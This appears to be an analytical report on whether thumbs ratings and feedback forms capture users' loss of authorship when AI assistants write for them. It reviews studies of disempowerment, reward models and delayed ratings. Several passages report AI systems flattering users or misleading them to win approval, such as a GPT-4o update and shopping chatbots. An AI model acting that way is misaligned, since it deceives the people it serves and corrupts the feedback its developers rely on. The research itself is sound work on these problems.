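The researchers measured a conversation's potential to distort a user's beliefs, judgements or actions. They couldn't check directly whether distortion had occurred, because a transcript seldom shows what a person values. A small Claude model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as routine technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on three counts: whether the assistant might distort the user's beliefs, whether the user relied on it to tell them what was right or wrong, and whether they handed over decisions or actions that should express their own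 values. In a validation set, over 95% of the grades were within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since it allows a mild case to be graded as moderate.

The count for actions comes closest to measuring loss of authorship. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, the most common pattern of this kind was complete scripting, in which Claude wrote a ready-to-use message and the user apparently sent it unchanged. The screening instructions also mention texts to partners, dating profiles and personal essays. But the same category includes people who ask whether to change jobs and may not send any message, so their approval is weak evidence of how people feel about ghostwritten messages.

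Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had above-baseline approval on all three counts. The pattern held in every subject area, so it doesn't arise just because people rate relationship advice more kindly than code. Timing may explain part of it, because approval of all conversations rose from 73–76% in the last three months of 2024 to 81–84% from April 2025 onwards, and conversations with disempowerment potential also became more common. If all of these had come from the best-rated month, timing alone would have put them 3.9 points above the baseline. Comparing conversations within each month would remove this problem.

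Even if the difference is real, it doesn't show that users liked the risky part of the conversation. Sharma and colleagues argue only that if users had noticed and disliked it, the ratings should have reflected this.

### Regret and false belief

The researchers also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred. For actions and value judgements, these signs often included regret, such as "I can't believe I listened to what you said", and approval of the conversations was well below the baseline. For beliefs, they looked for signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and in many cases the user had also acted on it. Approval of those conversations was above the baseline.

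The low ratings are partly a result of how the group was defined. Regret was one of the criteria, and someone who regrets sending a message is likely to click the thumbs-down.

The high ratings among people with false beliefs may also be partly a result of how the group was selected. Its users made remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which satisfied people tend to make. The contrast therefore shows that ratings matched what users thought of the conversation when they rated it, but it doesn't show which kind of harm was worse. A fairer test would measure how many of the users who reported sending a message Claude had written rated the conversation positively, however they felt about the message afterwards.

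The descriptions of regret come from the December sample, not from the rated conversations. Signs of distorted action appeared in 0.018% of that sample, or about 270 conversations. One summary covers about 50 cases in which people sent messages to romantic interests, relatives or ex-partners. The senders said things like "it wasn't me" and felt they had been playing someone else's game, and some recipients blocked or rejected them. To protect privacy, Claude wrote these summaries with quotations that convey what users meant but may not be their exact words.

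Sharma and colleagues consider their estimates a lower bound, because people who regret a message may never return to the conversation to say so. The bus-lane resident was more like the users who held false beliefs, mistaken but satisfied, until a shopkeeper questioned her and she learned of her mistake. Unless she then went back and told the assistant, her transcript would contain no regret and her thumbs-up would count as ordinary approval.

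### Testing a reward model on 360 prompts

A developer might avoid the problem if its reward model gave disempowering answers low scores. To test this, Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations, each ending with a message that invited a disempowering answer, such as a plea to be told what to do. A smaller model, instructed to validate users and give them firm directions, answered each one ten times. The researchers kept the 360 conversations that seemed most likely to produce disempowering answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each without those instructions, and Opus 4.5 judged whether each answer supported disempowerment.

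The study used best-of-N selection, which generates N answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. A larger N selects more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly. Suppose half of the possible answers to a request are disempowering. If the reward model's scores don't depend on whether an answer is disempowering, the selected answer will be disempowering half the time, however large N is. If the reward model always scores disempowering answers lower than the others, the selected answer will be disempowering only when all N answers are, which has a probability of (1/2)^N, or 25% for two answers, 6% for four and 0.4% for eight.

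Sharma and colleagues tried a standard reward model, which they call a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting answers with it didn't change the rate of disempowering answers much. It didn't correct the problem, but it also didn't show the strong preference for such answers that one might expect from the thumbs ratings.

A flat average can hide preferences that differ from one request to the next. In one example, a user and an assistant had worked together on a text message asking a roommate to pay the bills on time, but the user then hesitated to send it. An answer that told the user to send it scored 1.026, while one that gave similar reasons but ended by asking what the user was afraid of scored 0.626. If these scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, raters would choose the first answer about 60% of the time. In another example, an exhausted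 user asked the assistant to "just decide for me". An answer that made the decision scored almost a full point higher than one that gave much the same advice but returned the decision to the user. By the same formula, raters would choose the answer that decided about 73% of the time.

These examples also show why the grading is difficult. The grader sometimes gave different labels to answers with identical advice because one added something like "but you know best". In other cases, the researchers could see no difference between answers it had labelled differently. They conclude that the true effect may be smaller than they measured. But random errors could also make a real preference in the reward model look weaker than it is.

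For comparison, they simulated one reward model that always avoided disempowering answers and another that always chose them. Both relied on the same grader's labels. The first model's results therefore show that answers labelled as not disempowering were available, but not that users would have been better off with them.

Nobody trained an assistant in this test. The reward model could only select from answers that Sonnet 4.5 already gave, whereas reinforcement learning can make rare answers common. The requests were also artificial and deliberately provocative. The result is decent evidence that one company's ordinary reward model would not reliably remove disempowering answers, but it doesn't show that training on preferences creates them. The test also didn't cover ownership or voice, since an assistant can leave every decision to a writer and still give her a text that doesn't sound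 like her.

### When thumbs become a training signal

In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that was trained partly on thumbs ratings and turned out to be flattering. OpenAI believes that this new signal and the update's other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the launch, the company tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by measures such as thumbs ratings and usage. Some expert testers thought that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response. The company had thus used thumbs ratings both to train the model and to help decide whether the training had worked, and such a check can easily miss a fault that users enjoy.

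Meta's researchers decided against using such ratings as a direct reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how they developed AI characters for people to chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict users' behaviour, such as whether a user would give a message a thumbs-up or reply within ten minutes. They wanted to increase engagement, so they had good reason to use these signals if they could.

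Users often gave no reaction when a character asked a clarifying question, but gave a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed. The model trained on these ratings therefore learned to favour long answers over questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, when the character was thanking them or saying good night, so the model came to associate flattery with approval.

The other two problems were shortcuts for predicting ratings. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict a rating from the activity alone, regardless of the answer's quality. The predictions also depended too heavily on the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

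The finding about clarifying questions matters most for a writing assistant. An assistant could have preserved the resident's opinion by asking whether the six-month trial was important to her. But if she answers the question without rating it and gives a thumbs-up only to the finished paragraph, a model trained on her clicks will learn to skip the question, even if it didn't annoy her.

Nie and colleagues used the predictions only as extra scores for ranking candidate answers. The best candidates became examples for later training, so users' approval still influenced the characters, but less directly. An earlier failure had also made the team cautious. For the twelfth version of its model, a reward model scored the new answers higher than the old ones in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, yet a measure of how deeply users engaged fell by 2.9%. The team had optimised the characters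 so hard that the reward model's scores were no longer reliable.

The report gives no figures for the size of the four biases, and a thumbs-up for a fictional character may mean something different from a thumbs-up for a cover letter. Still, the first two biases concern when people click, and a person who has just received the letter she asked for has a similar reason to click then rather than while she is still answering questions about it.

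### Who clicks, and what the click covers

Users rarely rate their conversations with deployed assistants. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of Cider Chat, a coding assistant, rated about 0.6% of turns and 2% of conversations. In its account of the Claude study, Anthropic acknowledges that people who give feedback may not be typical users, and that they are more likely to rate conversations that were notably helpful or bad.

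This self-selection could produce the main result by itself. Someone who trusts Claude completely may be more likely both to let it make a decision for her and to give any conversation a thumbs-up. Conversations with disempowerment potential would then have higher approval even if each person rated them the same as her other conversations. Comparing several ratings from the same person, as in the reanalysis of PRISM, would help.

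People may also not think of the thumbs as a way to report a serious problem. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily chose the thumbs for unhelpful or irrelevant answers. When a scenario seemed more serious, such as a potentially harmful answer, some looked instead for a way to report it, and some wanted to tell the chatbot itself. A person who regrets an apology that Claude wrote for her might also skip the thumbs, and the ratings would then not include her complaint.

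Each rating in the Claude study also covers a whole conversation. If a user asks for five versions of a message, argues about the third and sends the fifth, one thumbs-up can't show which version she approved of. No one rated an alternative answer either, so many users could have approved of a scripted message and still have preferred a light edit of their own words, if Claude had offered one.

### Do people simply want to defer?

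Anthropic emphasises that these users asked for what they got, with requests like "write this for me", and were not passively manipulated by Claude. They usually accepted its answers with little objection. Sharma and colleagues therefore suggest that the ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer, and not just a short-term preference that users would later disown. The exhausted user who wanted somebody else to decide had a sensible reason to prefer the answer that did. Potential for disempowerment is also different from harm. The paper compares it to visiting a doctor, which most patients are right to do even though the doctor controls their treatment and much of what they understand about their illness.

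An outside judge may also miss what made a conversation worthwhile. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) examined an assistant that guided people through recipes and DIY tasks. When the researchers reduced ratings to positive or negative, outside annotators agreed with one another 80% of the time but with the users only 61% of the time (the correlations were 0.70 and 0.24). Users who finished their task gave the highest ratings. Similarly, a model that grades a transcript about a break-up message often can't know how the recipient reacted. If the model calls the conversation disempowering but the user approves of it, the model may be wrong.

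More recent data suggest that people often delegate deliberately and keep some control. Anthropic (2026) gave outside researchers access to aggregated data on Claude conversations from April and May 2026. A group at Stanford found that in over half of the conversations it studied, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. But people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations, and usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it verbatim. Claude sorted the conversations into these categories, so the figures depend on its judgement. People who set the direction can also still end up with a misstatement, as the resident did after writing the draft and asking for the improvements herself.

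If people have a lasting wish to defer, most should still be content after sending the message and seeing the result. Some users later felt regret, but they were too few, and the researchers identified them too selectively, to show how common regret is. A thumbs-up given before the message has had any effect is consistent with both explanations, so collecting more of these ratings won't show which is right.

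## Do later or more considered ratings differ from immediate ones?

Limited evidence suggests that people's ratings of an assistant can change if a company asks them to rate it again after the message has been sent, or to think harder before their first rating. The evidence on ownership is indirect, because no published experiment appears to have asked writers how much a text felt like theirs both when they finished it and days later.

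### Experience and thought

A survey that arrives a week later usually combines delay and reflection. Delay lets the writer see what her text did. Reflection makes her consider reasons she had overlooked, and it requires no new events. When the shopkeeper asks the bus-lane resident why his losses don't matter, she learns how a reader understood her paragraph. If the assistant had asked her to check each claim against her own draft before she clicked, she could have noticed the missing six-month trial within a minute.

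Delay and reflection should therefore reveal different losses:

| Loss | What could reveal it after a delay | What could reveal it on reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the expressed view | A reader responds to a claim she never meant to make | She compares the text with her draft, claim by claim |
| Voice | A relative remarks that it doesn't sound like her | She asks whether she would ever use these phrases |
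| Psychological ownership | She has to defend the text, or someone praises her for it | She considers what she put into it |
| Sense of agency | Very little, because her memory of the process fades | She recalls which decisions she made |

Delay can also hide a loss of authorship. If a councillor had praised the resident's forceful paragraph, she might have grown fonder of it and never checked whether it matched what she thought.

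### Asking again when an email arrives

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents BITE, a browser extension that collects two ratings of the same answer. When a conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini concerns one of nine topics, such as travel, homework or drafting email, a pop-up asks the user to rate the answer from 1 to 5 on several questions. The extension then checks the emails the user opens in Gmail. If an email is on the same topic as the conversation, and the words found in both make up more than half of their combined vocabulary, a second pop-up shows the user the original exchange and asks them to rate it again.

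Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and 71 of them received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. The ratings changed as follows:

| Rating | Rose | Fell | Average change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | .045 |
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above .1 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above .1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | .068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | .083 |

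On average, people thought worse of the answers on all five measures. Only the fall in trust had a p-value below the usual significance threshold of .05. Because running five tests raises the chance of getting a low p-value by luck, a common correction lowers the threshold to .01, which the fall in trust does not meet.

The ratings also came from only eight people, so one user who became disillusioned with her assistant could have produced many of the falls. The p values seem to account for this. If the test had treated every pair of ratings as independent, 29 falls and no rises in clarity would have given a p value far below .001. The test gives the reported value of .068 when four people all move in the same direction. If the researchers did compare people rather than individual ratings, the result for trust is based on at most eight data points.

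Random changes alone would also lower the average rating if most first ratings were high, because someone who starts with a 5 can only stay there or go down. BITE had no comparison group that rated answers again without a related email, so it can't show how much of the fall was due to this. It also can't separate the effect of delay from that of reflection, because the second pop-up showed users the whole exchange again. One participant said the repeated surveys had made them more conscious of how affirming the assistant tended to be.

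Interviews offer some evidence that experience mattered. One participant confidently emailed colleagues ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer applied. This resembles the resident's experience, except that the mistake concerned a fact about the workplace rather than the sender's own opinion. Reconsideration could also raise a rating. Another participant changed an answer's rating from "very" to "extremely" relevant after reading several papers on the subject of a school project.

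BITE provides little evidence about writing. Homework accounted for 69% of the recorded use, and shopping, productivity and travel for most of the rest. Email drafting, relationships, job applications and the other topics together made up less than 9%. The six questions covered helpfulness, accuracy, relevance, trust, clarity and harm, so a student who found an essay draft accurate and clear on both occasions would have had no way to report that it didn't feel like hers.

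### Showing raters the consequences first

Companies would have to wait for delayed ratings, and many users would never supply them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to get the benefit of delayed ratings without waiting for them. They argue that an immediate rating depends partly on what the user expects to happen later. A shopper who is told that a television has 8K resolution rates the conversation on the assumption that it does. Training on her ratings then rewards the assistant for raising her expectations, whether or not they are met.

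Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, has five steps:

1. A user asks a shop's chatbot which of three products meets her requirement. The chatbot has the full specifications and she doesn't.
2. She buys a product or leaves.
3. A "world model" simulates what happens next, such as whether the television turns out to have the resolution she needs.
4. An evaluator sees this outcome along with the conversation, and compares the interaction with another one.
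5. The chatbot trains on these comparisons.

In training, a Llama model played the user, the world model and the evaluator, so no humans gave ratings. Liang and colleagues separately scored each outcome for its true value to the user. A product that did not meet her requirement scored −1, leaving without buying scored 0, and a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable one. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback averaged 0.97 for satisfaction, on a scale from −1 to 1, but −0.71 for true value. One trained on hindsight feedback averaged only 0.41 for satisfaction, but 0.18 for true value.

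They also prove a theorem about how much hindsight an evaluator needs. Suppose that consequences arrive in steps, that the value of each step lies between fixed limits r_min and r_max, and that each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1. An evaluator sees the first N steps and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula. The score gap behind her choice then differs from the gap she would act on if she saw every consequence by at most

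γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9 and the limits are one point apart, this bound is 3.1 points after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. With enough hindsight, she therefore makes almost the same choices as someone who could see the whole future.

The theorem covers only the error from stopping early. It assumes that the rater correctly judges what she sees, apart from random noise, and that her preferences don't change. The second assumption is doubtful for writing, since people who wrote with a slanted assistant moved towards its opinion. The proof also doesn't show that the simulated consequences resemble the real ones.

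Liang and colleagues then tested two finished chatbots on 200 people. Each person received a requirement, consulted one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, which the researchers counted as regret.

| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Second rating | True value | Regret |
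|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People gave the two chatbots almost the same first rating, although one gave much worse advice. The typical session lasted about five minutes, so the later drop in ratings reflects what people learned rather than the passage of time. This is good evidence that a rating given after the outcome can reveal a harm that an immediate rating misses. However, this is a favourable case for later ratings, because the experimenters supplied the requirement and a product either met it or didn't.

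A simulator could probably anticipate some misstatements. Before the resident rated her paragraph, it could have several simulated readers estimate from the text how strongly she supports the bus lane, and show her their guesses. If her support is 60 out of 100 and they all guess about 80, she has a reason to reread the paragraph. Somebody would need to check that simulated readers respond as real ones do.

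A feeling of lost ownership would be much harder to predict than the television's resolution, which the world model in the shop could look up. To predict whether a letter will feel like the resident's own next week, the simulator would have to learn from writers' delayed reports, which researchers have yet to collect. Without that data, a simulation that showed her an imaginary friend who thought the letter didn't sound like her might itself make her feel that way.

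Writing also weakens the method's main safeguard. The world model in the shop needs only what the user bought, not what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating. A letter's consequences come from its text, so the simulator needs that text as input, and an assistant could learn to write letters that produce pleasant simulations.

Even in hindsight, users see only the results of the choice they made. One chatbot trained with hindsight feedback presented a $950 dishwasher as the only one with adjustable racks, when a $770 model had them too. The buyer got what she asked for and never heard about the cheaper one. Likewise, a writer who sends the polished draft doesn't find out how people would have responded to her own draft.

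### Ratings with little behind them

People also change their ratings when nothing has happened in between. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many ratings don't express a settled preference, and they sort these ratings into three kinds. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but was asked for one. A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind. A measurement artefact comes from the task itself, for example when a rater misreads the instructions.

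The idea of non-attitudes comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their earlier answers. Ghafouri and colleagues propose similar checks for AI ratings. A developer can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, reverse the order of the options, or compare a person's answers to different questions about the same value.

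They applied the first check to PRISM, where scores run from 1 to 100. In 44 cases, a person had rated the same answer to the same message more than once and given scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, including one in which a person scored a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They classed 14 as constructed preferences, including one in which a person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54. That answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind. Four cases were artefacts, and one looked like a genuine but unsettled opinion.

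These figures cover only ratings the researchers selected for being inconsistent, so they don't mean that 57% of all ratings are non-attitudes. The categories also depend on the researchers' view of whether a message gives anyone grounds for a preference. People in PRISM often scored several answers side by side, so the same greeting might get a low score next to a warmer one and a high score next to a worse one.

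In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful various requests are, the same people rated both requests in pairs that were worded differently but had equivalent meanings. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other for about 71% of pairs and more than 30 points apart for 17%. One person rated two versions of a request to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and 0.

A question about authorship could go wrong in each of these ways. A writer asked how much a parking complaint feels like hers may have no feeling about it and pick the middle of the scale. If she supplied the argument for a letter and the assistant supplied the wording, she may answer 6 out of 7 when she thinks of the argument and 3 when she thinks of the wording. She may also take "yours" to refer to copyright. Reflection should help most in the second case, because it can bring both the argument and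 the wording to mind at once, but it can't help in the first case, where she has no feeling to uncover.

The resident fits none of these categories. She had a real opinion about the bus lane, read the question correctly, and would probably have given the same rating the next morning, but her rating rested on a mistake about what the paragraph said. Consistency checks can identify unreliable ratings, but they would not flag hers. The writers that Röttger and colleagues studied also seem to have had real opinions, since their median confidence in their views on the propositions was 74 out of 100.

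### The same comparison three days later

A delayed rating is easier to interpret if we know how much ratings change anyway. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured this on a small scale. People compared two answers to questions they had previously put to ChatGPT. One of the answers drew on personal information about them. Ten of these people returned three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer 68.0% of the time. Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better".

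The third of choices that changed may still have reflected real preferences. Suppose someone leans towards answer A strongly enough to choose it 80% of the time. She will choose A on both occasions in 64% of cases and B on both in 4%, so her two choices will agree only 68% of the time even if her underlying preference never changes. The comparison is rough, because some people may have answered "about the same" on the second occasion, but it shows that ordinary noise in the Bradley–Terry formula could produce this much disagreement. Evidence that delay changes people's minds therefore has to come from changes that mostly go in one direction, as they did in BITE.

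Other judgements are steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were, and their ratings were highly stable when they saw the same pair again after a substantial delay and in reverse order. Similarity depends more on the text than on the rater's preferences. A writer might likewise be more consistent about whether a letter contains a claim she doesn't believe than about how much she prefers the letter.

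The researchers in the ChatGPT experiment kept only the strong preferences for training and testing their reward model, because the slight ones were so inconsistent. This makes sense if slight preferences are mostly noise, but it could discard evidence of an authorship loss. In the earlier example, a resident who fully counts her loss of authorship would choose the light edit over the polished draft only 60% of the time. She might well call the light edit "slightly better", because its advantage in authorship barely outweighs its rougher prose. A filter for strong preferences would then remove her judgement while keeping the judgements of people who love the polish.

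### Does giving reasons help?

Asking for reasons can improve decisions about AI edits. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) had students write a short proposal for a data analysis and then gave each of them eight AI suggestions. Four were sound and four had deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references. In the main comparison of 129 students, some had to explain in writing why they accepted or rejected each suggestion. They accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% among students who only had to decide. Their acceptance of sound suggestions didn't fall (86%, against 81% in the other group), so the requirement made them more selective and not just more suspicious.

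The students' justifications were often superficial, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from careful reasoning. Having to write something may just have slowed them down. A knowledgeable outsider could also have recognised the flaws. The experiment didn't test whether justifying a decision helps people notice errors that depend on what the writer meant, such as a suggestion that changes "may" to "will" when the writer meant "may".

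Stopping to reread may help people catch text they skipped the first time. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read pairs of answers before choosing between them. They tended to skip the later part of an answer, and were more likely to reread the answer they chose than the one they rejected. Someone who reads a rewrite this way could miss a change in the last two sentences, and a second look at the version she chose would mostly confirm her choice.

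People can also give convincing reasons for choices they never made. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two AI answers and explain why. On four of each person's comparisons, the page that asked for the explanation secretly presented the rejected answer as their choice. People failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One person had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. They then praised the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, for giving "specific and accurate information".

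Some explanations fit the original choice, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, so they weren't always inventing reasons. Participants were also judging unfamiliar answers they could no longer compare side by side. A writer would probably notice if someone swapped her own letter for a different one, but she might miss a smaller change.

The greater danger is that giving reasons changes the preference. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people defended political answers that researchers had secretly reversed, and their voting intentions then shifted. In the same way, a resident who must explain why the polished paragraph is better might persuade herself that the council should introduce the bus lane now. Prompts that supply reasons can also steer people. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people rated an answer's plausibility differently when they read AI-written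 arguments for or against it.

Raters' written reasons are an unreliable guide to what influenced their ratings. When *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to classify raters' explanations, only 5.9% mentioned style. The researchers had told raters to concentrate on substance and took this as a sign that the guidance had worked. They may be right, but raters in other datasets clearly favour headings, lists and length. People may reward such features without noticing, or not mention them because they sound like poor reasons. For example, a writer who picks a draft for its polish may sincerely explain that it makes her point better.

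### What writers remember after a week

A delayed question about ownership also depends on memory. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, had 184 people think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the oceans and write a sentence about each one. Sometimes they took the idea from a chatbot, sometimes the sentence, sometimes both and sometimes neither. About a week later, they saw the sentences again and said where each idea and sentence had come from. The estimated chances of a correct answer were:

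| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When people had put the AI's idea into their own words, they later credited themselves with the idea about 62% of the time. Their average confidence in these answers was still 80 out of 100, and they were no more confident when they were right. When the AI had put their own idea into words, they credited the AI with it about 36% of the time.

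Zindulka and colleagues didn't measure how much ownership people felt over the sentences, but mistakes like these could raise or lower a delayed ownership rating. Someone who has forgotten that the assistant suggested her argument may feel more ownership after a week, while someone who remembers the assistant's fluent wording may underrate her ownership of a letter whose argument was hers. The experiment probably overstates how confused people would be about a real letter or wedding speech, because participants produced 40 short items in one session and had no stake in them.

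Existing ownership studies don't show whether any of this happens. The experiments described earlier, including Zhang and colleagues', measured ownership as part of the writing study itself. The Claude logs contain remarks from people who regretted sending a message, but only from those who came back to say so. Researchers can ask about regret directly. In *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024), an app reminded participants every evening to say how much they regretted each session of phone use it had recorded. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent study of messages written with AI.

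### Which judgement should count?

Suppose the resident gives the paragraph 5 out of 5 on Monday and 2 out of 5 a week later. A developer training on her ratings has to decide how to handle the disagreement.

The philosophical case for considered judgement draws on Frankfurt's account of when a motive is a person's own. Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires about what to want. An addict who wants the drug but wishes she weren't moved by that desire doesn't identify with it. Similarly, a writer may enjoy polished prose but, when she thinks about it, not want that enjoyment to decide what goes out under her name. Asking her to reflect lets her say whether she endorses the enjoyment that a click records.

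Gary Watson objected that a second-order desire is still only a desire, so it isn't clear why it should have special authority. A writer's wish to sound like herself may come from a fashionable suspicion of AI, just as her wish for polish may come from years of wanting to be taken seriously. If she comes to value her voice only after being surveyed about it three times, her later answer isn't obviously more authentic than her earlier one.

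Later ratings have problems besides forgetting. After the shopkeeper's complaint, the resident may believe that she had doubts about the paragraph all along, which is hindsight bias. Luck also affects later ratings. Two people might send the same accurate apology, and one is forgiven while the other is blocked. Their ratings will differ even though the text was equally accurate for both. Some of this luck averages out over many users, so a developer can learn which messages tend to succeed. But these ratings don't measure authorship, because a letter that misrepresents its sender may still get her what she asked for.

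Asking the question can also create dissatisfaction. A writer who was content with her letter may start to wonder whether it still feels like hers when a pop-up asks her. General warnings about AI's effects did not reliably change writers' choices in Röttger and colleagues' study, so people may not be very suggestible about this. But a repeated, personal question is a stronger prompt than a warning, and one BITE participant did become more critical because of the surveys. Tao and colleagues' result offers a way to check. A prompt that lowers ratings mainly for texts that misstate the writer's view is probably helping her notice something, while one that lowers ratings equally for texts that match her view exactly is probably creating dissatisfaction.

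When a writer rates whether a text expresses her view, her later rating should usually prevail if she has since learned something that was already true of the text when she first rated it. On Monday, the resident's paragraph already lacked the six-month trial, so her later rating corrects a mistake. The sender of the accurate apology has learned only how the recipient reacted, which is no reason to revise a rating of whether the apology said what the sender meant.

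This rule doesn't settle cases in which a feeling has changed. If a letter felt like the writer's own on Monday but no longer does a week later, both ratings may be accurate. A developer who keeps only one would lose either how the writer felt when she decided to send the letter or her later wish that she had written it herself.

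## How could a feedback form record a cost to agency?

A developer can learn whether a text says what the writer thinks, or still feels like hers, only by asking her. The French public service compar:IA already collects more than votes. Visitors can give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and add optional tags. The positive tags are "useful", "complete", "creative" and "clear formatting", and the negative ones are "incorrect", "superficial" and "instructions not followed". Visitors who haven't reacted to individual answers can vote for one of the two models, or call them equal, and also add tags. None of these tags means "does not say what I think". If the bus-lane resident ticked "incorrect", a developer would assume a factual error. "Instructions not followed" would fit only if she had told the assistant to keep the six-month trial.

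Adding the missing tag would be easy, but the results would be hard to interpret. An unticked box may mean that the text matches exactly what the visitor thinks, or that she didn't bother to tick it. In the compar:IA data that Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed in *Worth the Wait?*, visitors cast a final vote in 36% of conversations and reacted to an individual answer in 13%.

People also seem to use tags to justify a choice. To save money, compar:IA sometimes showed visitors a stored answer instead of generating a new one. New answers appeared gradually, as the model wrote them, while stored ones usually appeared in full in under a second. Chen and colleagues found 265 texts that had received votes in both forms. On average, the same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. When it appeared at once, voters were also 23 percentage points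 less likely to tag it as complete and 7 points more likely to tag it as incorrect.

A tag for "does not say what I think" could reflect the same general impression. Developers could test this by varying how quickly a text appears and, separately, by changing "may" to "will" in some copies. If the tag is a good measure of the expressed view, its use should change with the wording but not with the speed.

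Six other designs would give developers more to work with:

| Design | What it records | Who supplies it, and when | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings | How well each text says what the writer thinks and sounds like her | The writer, before she chooses | Similar questions in experiments |
| Own draft as an option | A choice that includes the writer's own text | The writer, after reading the AI version | A large experiment |
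| Prior position | The writer's opinion and readers' guesses about it | The writer, before any AI text appears, and readers later | A large experiment, with a different main comparison |
| Edits | What the writer changes, undoes or discards | Software, while she works | Training on edits by simulated users |
| Follow-up | The same ratings again | The writer, days after sending | A two-week study of eight people, with little writing |
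| Pay | What the writer gives up to have AI help, or demands to accept it | The writer, before she starts | An experiment with 379 people |

### Separate ratings

In the simplest design, the writer rates each text on two statements, "This says what I think" and "This sounds like me", and then chooses between the texts. If two AI drafts both drop the six-month trial, she can give both 3 out of 10. Because she rates the texts before choosing, she is also less able to use the ratings to justify her choice.

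*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) used the opposite order. People picked an answer first and then rated how important various reasons had been, including that it "reflected my values or cultural perspective". This reason averaged 66.9 out of 100, compared with 82.5 for being well written and coherent. People evidently can answer such a question, but a low score could mean either that the answer misrepresented their values or that values were irrelevant to the request, as with a recipe.

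Ratings can record any loss the writer feels, but not a change she has missed. The resident, for example, would have rated her polished paragraph highly. Writers' ratings of their own voice have the same weakness, as the study of vows and apologies showed.

A writer could also mark exactly where the problem is. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked the passages they liked and disliked and explained why. A model then rewrote the disliked passages one by one, and each pair of successive versions became a preference comparison. Training on these pairs worked better than training on ordinary choices between two answers. The resident could use such a tool to mark the claim that the council should introduce the lane now. She couldn't mark the six-month trial, because the rewrite left it out. To prevent such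 omissions, she would have to mark the sentences in her own draft that must be kept, ideally before she sees the rewrite.

### The writer's draft and her prior position

If the form includes the writer's own draft as an option, it can record losses that all the AI versions share. Röttger and colleagues showed that this is practical when researchers pay people to write a draft first. But a single vote still combines judgments about quality and authorship.

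Many people use an assistant to avoid writing a draft. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) describes a similar dilemma in research on personalisation. Critics objected that participants in an earlier framework, PRELUDE, only edited summaries instead of writing them, but writing from scratch would probably be a worse experience for them. A developer could add the option "I would rather write this myself" to the form, although a writer who picks it supplies no text for comparison.

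A feedback form could record the writer's position before she sees any AI text. Comparing that position directly with readers' later estimates of it can reveal a change she doesn't notice. Röttger and colleagues collected the data for this comparison, but it wasn't their main one. Besides rating her support from 0 to 100, the writer could list the points she wants to make.

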